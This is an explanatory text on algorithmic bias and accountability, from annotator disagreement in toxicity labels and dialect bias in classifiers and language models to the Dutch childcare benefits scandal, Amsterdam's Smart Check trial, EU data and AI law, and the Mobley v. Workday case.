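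### Giving the benefit of the doubt

The researchers suggest that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it, but wrongly reporting a violation may harm the person wearing it. The threshold formula from the COMPAS dispute shows how this could work. If both mistakes are equally bad, a worker should say yes whenever the probability is above 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 67%. A worker who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then call it short but say it doesn't break the rule.

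This is a hypothesis. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens" (*Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, 2023). They did test some other explanations. The gap remained when they told the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. It made no significant difference whether workers judged compliance or violation, or whether they marked the features before or after giving their verdict.

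Which labels are right is also debatable. Balagopalan and colleagues prefer the verdicts of people who have read the rule, because the model is meant to reproduce those judgements. But people may judge some cases more leniently than others because of who is involved. A teacher might overlook one pupil's short skirt and report another's, and a question about length alone would leave less room for that. The researchers reply that factual labels can be biased too, and recommend collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit prejudice, though they admit this is expensive.

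Nobody knows how often developers enforce rules with factual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that it is standard practice, but could identify only a few examples because companies disclose so little. One was Perspective API, a free Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is.

### Majority votes on toxic language

To build a classifier for toxic language, developers usually pay several people to label each comment and keep the majority's label. This works well when the minority has made mistakes, but people often disagree about offensive language because they hold different views. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a hate-speech dataset in which agreement between annotators was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an emotion dataset in which it was 0.27.

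Suppose 30% of possible annotators find a phrase offensive, including most of the people it targets. If a developer picks three annotators at random, a majority will call the phrase offensive 21.6% of the time. With five annotators the figure is 16.3%, and with a hundred or so it is almost zero. Hiring more people therefore makes the minority's view less likely to appear in the labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that with only a few annotators, the same phrase may count as offensive in one post and harmless in the next because different people labeled each post.

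Testing a classifier against majority labels also makes it look better than many users would find it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which classifiers scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.73 when researchers properly accounted for the labels from people outside the majority.

### African American English

African American English is a group of dialects that are common among Black Americans and have their own grammar and vocabulary. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and gave an equivalent in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

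They traced the problem to the labels. One widely used dataset contained about 25,000 tweets, which its creators had found by searching for words from an online list of hate-speech terms. At least three workers had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on this dataset classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers.

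The same classifier was more accurate overall on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Presumably the workers had called most of those tweets offensive, so a model that did the same usually matched their labels. The false alarms were also measured against the workers' labels, which may themselves have been too harsh. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found a bias against African American English in all of them.

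Sap and colleagues then had new workers label 1,351 tweets. Without information about dialect or race, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Either way, the tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on the developer's instructions.

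Annotators' ratings also depend on their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which included denying that racial inequality exists, rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so the scale accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings.

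Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, so hiring more Black annotators might do little about this particular error. These results suggest that annotators' race sometimes predicts their labels poorly, although Black participants did find anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, says that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male point of view, which may still be true in general.

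### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can keep all the labels instead of reducing them to one. The simplest method is to train a model to predict how annotators would split, for example that 40% would call a comment toxic. Another is to predict each annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a network with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, and tested it on detecting hate speech and six emotions. It predicted the majority's answer at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels. It also better indicated which posts people would disagree about, which a platform could use to decide what to send to a human moderator.

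*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on both methods, with datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. One team improved its predictions by adding information about the annotators. Their nationality and ethnicity helped most.

A platform still has to leave a comment up or take it down. Gordon and colleagues let a moderator choose explicitly whose judgments decide this, by selecting a jury. The jury might be six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups. The program picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would vote, and repeats this with other juries of the same make-up to reach a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as those people effectively had in a large toxicity dataset.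 These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

The method doesn't determine who should sit on the jury. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving more seats to women and Black people because they are common targets of online abuse. Others could argue that a rule for everybody should reflect the whole public, or that the jury should also include people whose posts are often removed by mistake. A moderator could also fill the jury with people who see nothing wrong with racist posts. The researchers acknowledge that their argument assumes whoever uses the method has good intentions.

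The alternative is to write a detailed policy and tell annotators to apply it regardless of their own views. This reduces disagreement by giving the decision to whoever writes the policy, but annotators still influence the labels. Sap and colleagues note that many hate-speech datasets came with detailed definitions, and some still showed bias against African American English.

### Language models and dialect

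Developers of large language models use both methods. They ask people to compare a model's answers, train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They also write guidelines on how the model should behave and have people or other models grade its answers against them. A user can also give a language model a rule and have it classify violations directly. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both the wording of a rule and its purpose affected models' judgements, as they do people's. But the models' judgements also shifted with the wording of the instructions and the labels on the rating scale.

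Errors in toxicity labels can affect language models too. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective to grade their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. A filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse will remove harmless text written in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often preferred other texts. (Perspective itself will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

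The best-known evidence on how language models treat African American English is a study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. In the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), they asked models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The models also associated these speakers with stereotypes more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people about African Americans.

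When a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, the models' descriptions were much more positive. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that such training can hide the prejudice without removing it. This is plausible, since raters can easily recognise an insult to a named group but would find it hard to spot, in a single answer, a slightly worse opinion of someone who writes in dialect.

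Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, and the difference grew considerably when they were given both tweets together, as they would be when ranking candidates. Naming the dialects widened the difference further, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the group produced more positive descriptions. After further safety training, the models still showed a pronounced bias when the dialect was named.

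These results don't contradict the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which found no racial gap in recent models' hiring decisions. That audit used names and hobbies to signal race, and a model unaffected by either could still respond to grammar. A preference for standard English may be reasonable if the job is editing legal documents, but it is irrelevant to whether somebody committed a crime.

A model can also predict unequal treatment without endorsing it. If a user asks which of two applicants is more likely to get a flat, an accurate answer may have to reflect discrimination by landlords. A question about who deserves the flat calls for a different answer. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) presents a benchmark of 697 scenarios, each in both a descriptive and a normative form. A test with only descriptive questions could misclassify a correct description of an unfair housing market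 as prejudice.

### The American demand for neutral models

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under its two main principles, language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

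The White House budget office followed with guidance for agencies in December 2025. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued its own guidance, with template contract language, on 20 October 2026. The Pentagon's memo describes compliance as mandatory and requires the department to get enough information from a contractor to determine whether a model meets the principles.

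There is a reasonable case for such a demand. Federal agencies serve people of every political view, and an official who uses a model to summarise evidence may not notice a slant in the summary. Research shows that annotators' beliefs affect their labels, and a model trained on those labels could pick up a slant. Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate-speech datasets chose workers for their liberal views. The order also lets developers include a political judgement if users can see it. This exception is sensible because the main danger is influence that nobody notices.

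Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political neutrality in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A second model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the first model refused either request. OpenAI's test includes questions on each topic in both neutral and politically slanted wording, and a grading model checks the answers for bias, such as giving a personal political opinion or covering only one side.

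The result of any such test depends on which questions it includes. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers to 60% of immigration questions and 40% of tax questions, and right-leaning answers to the rest. On a test with 30 immigration questions and 10 tax questions, it will give 22 left-leaning answers and 18 right-leaning ones. With 10 immigration questions and 30 tax questions, the figures are reversed, although both tests count the same model's answers accurately.

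A test that scores answers as left or right also needs a centre. British conservatives commonly support publicly funded health care for everyone, but that position is on the left in American politics, and the centre in either country can move within a few years. Anthropic's pairs avoid part of this problem by comparing two sides with each other instead of with a midpoint, but somebody must still decide which disputes have two sides that deserve equal treatment. If one party's voters mostly reject a well-supported scientific finding, a model that treats both views equally will break the order's rule on truthfulness, and one that states the finding may look partisan.

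The tests are still useful. If a model writes a persuasive essay for one party's tax plan and refuses to write one for the other's, almost anyone would call that uneven, wherever they put the centre. Cases are harder when people disagree about whether a change corrects an error or promotes an ideology. A developer who retrains a toxicity filter to stop flagging African American English could describe the change as removing false alarms, which would serve the order's aim of accuracy. An official who thinks the original labels were right could call it DEI. The Pentagon's guidance allows its buyers to tailor the contract language to each purchase, so offices may judge the same change differently.

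## The Dutch benefits scandal and accountability in European law

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to help choose which new claims for childcare benefit to check. It had trained the model on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect under the rules. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many over small paperwork mistakes, and made them repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model treated non-citizens unfairly, but harsh recovery rules and officials' own searches probably caused most of the harm.

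### How the model chose claims

The Netherlands refunds part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a mistake in a claim can leave a family owing money.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The target variable was whether a claim was incorrect, which is not the same as whether it was fraudulent. The model used several dozen features, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. Each month officials manually checked the 100 highest-scoring claims, but they couldn't see why the model had picked them. During the check, the tax authority could delay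 payment, and it usually asked the parent for documents.

One of the model's features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being a citizen raised the score, but never enough to produce a high score without other risk factors. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a later decision imposing fines, the finance minister explained that the feature came from what officials had found in earlier checks. If officials had checked non-citizens more often or more strictly, this could have created a feedback loop like the one in police forecasts.

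The tax authority dropped citizenship as a feature in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone there had judged it discriminatory. The tax authority said that better public information and a clearer application form had reduced the number of mistakes. If developers remove features only when they stop being predictive, they will keep a discriminatory feature as long as it improves predictions.

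### How a small mistake became a large debt

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that, after a check, the tax authority could reclaim all of a parent's benefits and stop future ones because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and a poor family gets 96% of it back. The family should pay the remaining €400 but pays only €200. Under a proportionate rule, the tax authority might recognise €9,800 of the costs and reclaim €192. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €9,600. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe about €3,330, because it had received less.

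Officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. If that parent also owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Both families in the example would exceed the €3,000 limit, but neither would exceed it under the proportionate rule. The limit was itself a crude classifier. The tax authority used the size of a debt as evidence of intent, mainly so that officials could process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

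Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep pursuing parents even when the accusations were weak. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

If the tax authority had picked claims at random, it would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent would still have faced financial ruin over a missing signature. If the recovery rules had been proportionate, the same biased model would still have discriminated against non-citizens by causing them delays and extra paperwork, but few families would have lost their homes.

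The number of checks also suggests that the model played a limited part. At 100 a month, it could have selected about 6,900 claims between the start of 2013 and October 2018, but 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. This calculation is rough because the tax authority also said that, in principle, it checked every claim scoring above 0.8. Even so, most of these parents probably came to officials' attention in some other way.

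Another way was a search for organised fraud, which often focused on childcare agencies and their customers. The team responsible sometimes looked up the model's scores but did not use them to choose its cases. Officials used nationality much more directly in these searches than the model did. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they requested data on everyone with that nationality who had applied for benefits, including 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit. The searches could also bring a Dutch citizen under suspicion because of a second nationality, which the model did not do. Amnesty International reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

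### Findings, fines and compensation

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. After its report, the cabinet admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million: €750,000 for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities unnecessarily, €1 million for using nationality in the risk model, and €1 million for using it in the search for organised fraud. The authority found both uses of nationality discriminatory as well as unlawful. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

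The authority's reasoning about the model was fairly narrow. Foreigners who live lawfully in the Netherlands can claim the benefit, so citizenship alone doesn't show whether somebody is entitled to it. The model's citizenship feature therefore made lawful residents look suspicious. To measure eligibility instead, the authority suggested a feature that would also accept EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit.

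The investigation took longer than it should have. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority said it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Another official corrected this statement only in April 2019.

Amnesty International went further and called the model racial profiling. The government replied in August 2021 that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This reply was weak, particularly because the minister had accepted the data protection authority's findings a year earlier. But inferring racial profiling from the use of nationality is harder to justify for the model than for the officials' searches, because the model gave extra points to a German living in Amsterdam but not to the many Dutch citizens with a migrant background.

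Counts of the victims vary. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, fewer than the 42,000 who had come forward by mid-2021. By then, 19,000 had received the minimum of €30,000 that the government promised each wronged parent. Almost 70,000 parents had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023. The government accepted more than half of them as victims, and in 2026 it was still settling claims for larger losses. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

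### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features.

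The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit of the project, notes that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half the examples were labelled as worth investigating, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The audit gives these results for the original model.

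| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants on the last. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict between measures. The figures imply that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others worth investigating, and with different base rates the measures can't all be equal for both groups.

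The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. But when base rates differ, applicants who have done nothing wrong can still face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in the other. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation.

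The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and the label "worth investigating". The difference in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap on the table's last measure grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents.

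### What the live trial found

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. (The municipality announced a trial from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.) The model flagged more people than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, as women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-citizens.

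The model may have flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data were positive, which tends to make scores too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold from 0.56. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighted model had looked fair on the earlier applications, so the applicants may have changed, or the samples may have been small enough for chance to affect the result.

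In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the trial. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the team could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, though some members wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, had opposed it. The Council's criticism led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 the Council asked the city to end the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was therefore disproportionate. This objection would apply equally to an unbiased model, so no fairness test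 could resolve it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against groups such as migrant women. Loek Berkers, who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and not corrected. Berkers is right that caseworkers should get the same scrutiny as models. But a model that leads to more investigations of applicants and barely improves the results has failed even if it is fair, so the city had good reason to stop.

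Unlike the national tax authority, Amsterdam gave outsiders its code when they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only the totals. The auditors had to trust those totals, but the arrangement let them find the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for.

In an April 2026 Cursor article, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says that it's only really possible to establish discrimination after it has occurred. Weerts suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. A clearer form apparently helped do this for childcare benefit.

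### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped another Dutch system, SyRI, which combined records from several public bodies to identify people at higher risk of benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union had sued the state. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life.

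Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life for a good reason, but the interference has to be proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason. But the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked. The court also noted that the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination that nobody could assess.

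The claimants didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. As in the Canadian prison case, *Ewert*, the government lost partly because it could not show that its tool had adequate safeguards. Article 8 is therefore useful for challenging secret government systems. It offers less to a parent who wants money back, and a government may be able to satisfy the court with a more open version of the same system.

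### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers private companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with safeguards such as the right to have a person review the decision.

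In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed what had seemed a large gap in the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Until then, a credit agency could say that it only calculated scores, and a bank could say that its staff made the decisions. The case involved a woman who had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender her score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

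In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court considered what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

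Dutch parents could use the *SCHUFA* ruling to argue that the risk score was itself a decision, since it determined which payments the tax authority held back. They would have to show that the delay affected them significantly. The ruling would help less against the later demand for repayment, because an official made that demand after looking at the parent's documents. The official may have relied on a missing signature rather than the score, and an explanation of the score would not have told the parent which signature was missing.

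The data protection authority also set out to examine possible breaches of Article 22. But it based its fines on the GDPR's more general rules, which require an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use the data fairly. These rules apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. The regulator could also inspect the tax authority's offices and demand the model's scorecards, which parents could not do.

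### The AI Act's rules on data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to apply before a model harms anyone. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits or has to repay them. The childcare model would probably be high-risk under this definition.

Article 10 requires the developer to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent or reduce them. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, creating a feedback loop. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose.

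These duties are sensible but vague. Ceccon and colleagues write that the law requires bias checks without defining how developers should do them. Developers who concentrate on making their data representative may also miss the greater harm from wrong labels. As a first step, Ceccon and colleagues propose documenting such faults with a standard set of measurements called a Data Bias Profile. The profile could warn a developer about suspicious labels, but somebody would still have to decide what "worth investigating" should mean before counting the errors in a dataset like Amsterdam's.

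Testing for bias often requires information that privacy law restricts. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and some other sensitive matters. Nationality, sex and age are not on that list, so Amsterdam could test for bias by these traits more easily than for bias by ethnicity. Article 10 of the AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed sensitive data to find and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

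The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, widened this exception to cover organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems. EU lawmakers kept the condition that the use be strictly necessary, although the European Commission had proposed relaxing it. The change should make hidden bias easier to find, but it also means more organisations may hold data that could do serious harm if leaked or misused. The Dutch tax authority had stored second nationalities for years without needing them.

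The same amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including the rest of Article 10. According to National Law Review, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as public benefits and recruitment. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay gives developers more time to prepare, and technical standards may be ready by the new dates. Until then, people harmed by such systems have to rely mainly on the older laws.

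### Gaps in equality and data protection law

Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2018 that equality law and data protection law were the most useful existing tools against discrimination by AI, provided that regulators enforced them. But most equality laws cover only protected characteristics, and a model can sort people into a group that matches none of these and still treat them unfairly. For example, the childcare model considered how far parents lived from their nursery. If distance was unrelated to ethnicity, sex or any other protected characteristic, the parents it disadvantaged would have no discrimination case under these laws, even if distance had nothing to do with whether their benefit claims were correct.

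Data protection law can fill some of this gap because it covers personal data of every kind. But a model that describes patterns in a population may contain no personal data, so the law may apply only when somebody collects data to train the model or uses it on a person. Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended additional rules for particular sectors rather than one set of rules for all AI. The AI Act is a compromise that sets general duties for a list of specific uses.

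### Whether developers can automate legal fairness

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European judges decide discrimination cases in context, without fixed numerical thresholds. A judge has to determine which group suffered a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large the disadvantage must be and whether it was justified. Courts have answered these questions differently in different cases, so a developer can't turn them into a formula in advance.

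"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes giving judges a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point. Among people who are alike in some relevant way, it compares a group's share of those who got the bad outcome with its share of those who got the good one. Suppose a benefits office flags 120 of 2,000 claims, as follows.

| Claims | Flagged | Non-citizens among the flagged | Not flagged | Non-citizens among the rest |
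|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| High income | 20 | 2 (10%) | 980 | 98 (10%) |
| Total | 120 | 42 (35%) | 1,880 | 458 (24%) |

Overall, non-citizens make up 35% of the flagged claims and 24% of the rest, but the difference disappears among people with similar incomes. To decide whether this clears the office, the judge has to decide whether income is an acceptable reason for more checks. The office could argue that poorer families receive larger payments, so errors cost more. A claimant could answer that checking poor people more often merely moves the unfairness from citizenship to income.

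This is a good argument against software that certifies a model as legally fair. It's less helpful to a developer who has to choose a model now and may not face a judge for years. Amsterdam had to choose a fairness measure without knowing which one a court would prefer. Wachter and colleagues' statistic would at least make different developers' results easier to compare.

### When bias is direct discrimination

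Lawyers often assume that biased models discriminate indirectly, because few models openly use a protected characteristic. In court, an organisation can try to justify indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination is usually unlawful whatever the reason for it.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that more of these cases count as direct discrimination than lawyers tend to think. They draw on a British case about a swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only Mr James had to pay. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination despite the council's good intentions, because the pension age itself depended on sex.

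A model can use a similar criterion without anyone choosing it. Amazon's hiring model marked down graduates of certain women's colleges, a penalty that would fall almost entirely on women. Adams-Prassl and colleagues also argue that a model may discriminate directly if it reproduces the prejudice of the people who made the original decisions. On that view, the invented employer whose panel rejected qualified people from one district might be unable to defend its model as neutral, even though the model used only qualifications and addresses. Much would depend on why the panel rejected those applicants.

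The argument has limits. Many proxies are much less closely tied to a protected group than attendance at a women's college is to sex, and if every correlation with a protected group counted as direct discrimination, little would be left of indirect discrimination. Courts would also have to decide how closely a feature must match a group, and how much prejudice the labels must contain, for the discrimination to be direct.

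The childcare model openly treated people differently by nationality, which the EU's Racial Equality Directive does not cover. A parent relying on the directive would have to show a link with ethnic origin. Because citizenship is a loose proxy for ethnic origin, indirect discrimination would be easier to claim than direct discrimination. A direct discrimination claim would be stronger if prejudiced officials had labelled the training examples, but the parent would need evidence of how they had labelled them. The data protection authority avoided this problem by relying on the GDPR's fairness requirement and the broader bans on discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights treaties. It asked whether the tax authority had treated comparable people differently, to their disadvantage and without an objective justification, so it did not have to decide whether nationality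 was a proxy for race.

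## Mobley v. Workday and liability for a vendor's model

The Dutch tax authority used its own model, but many American employers rent screening software from another company. If the software discriminates, a rejected applicant has to work out whether to sue the employer or the vendor. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, is about whether the vendor can be liable. Workday counts two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies as customers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies the claims, and no court has yet decided whether its tools discriminate.

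### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard allegedly rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

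Mobley alleged that Workday's tools were trained on biased data. His résumé gave his college and his graduation year, 1995, from which a program could infer his race and age. He also alleged that the personality tests some employers required disadvantaged people with depression or anxiety.

American law on job discrimination applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed much of the amended complaint to proceed.

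Lin relied on the federal statutes' definition of an employer, which includes an employer's "any agent." She reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do the work. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its program takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

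At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable.

The judge rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, which left only the disparate impact claims. Because a judge has to assume at this stage that the alleged facts are true, the ruling established that a vendor can be an agent, but not that Workday acted as one.

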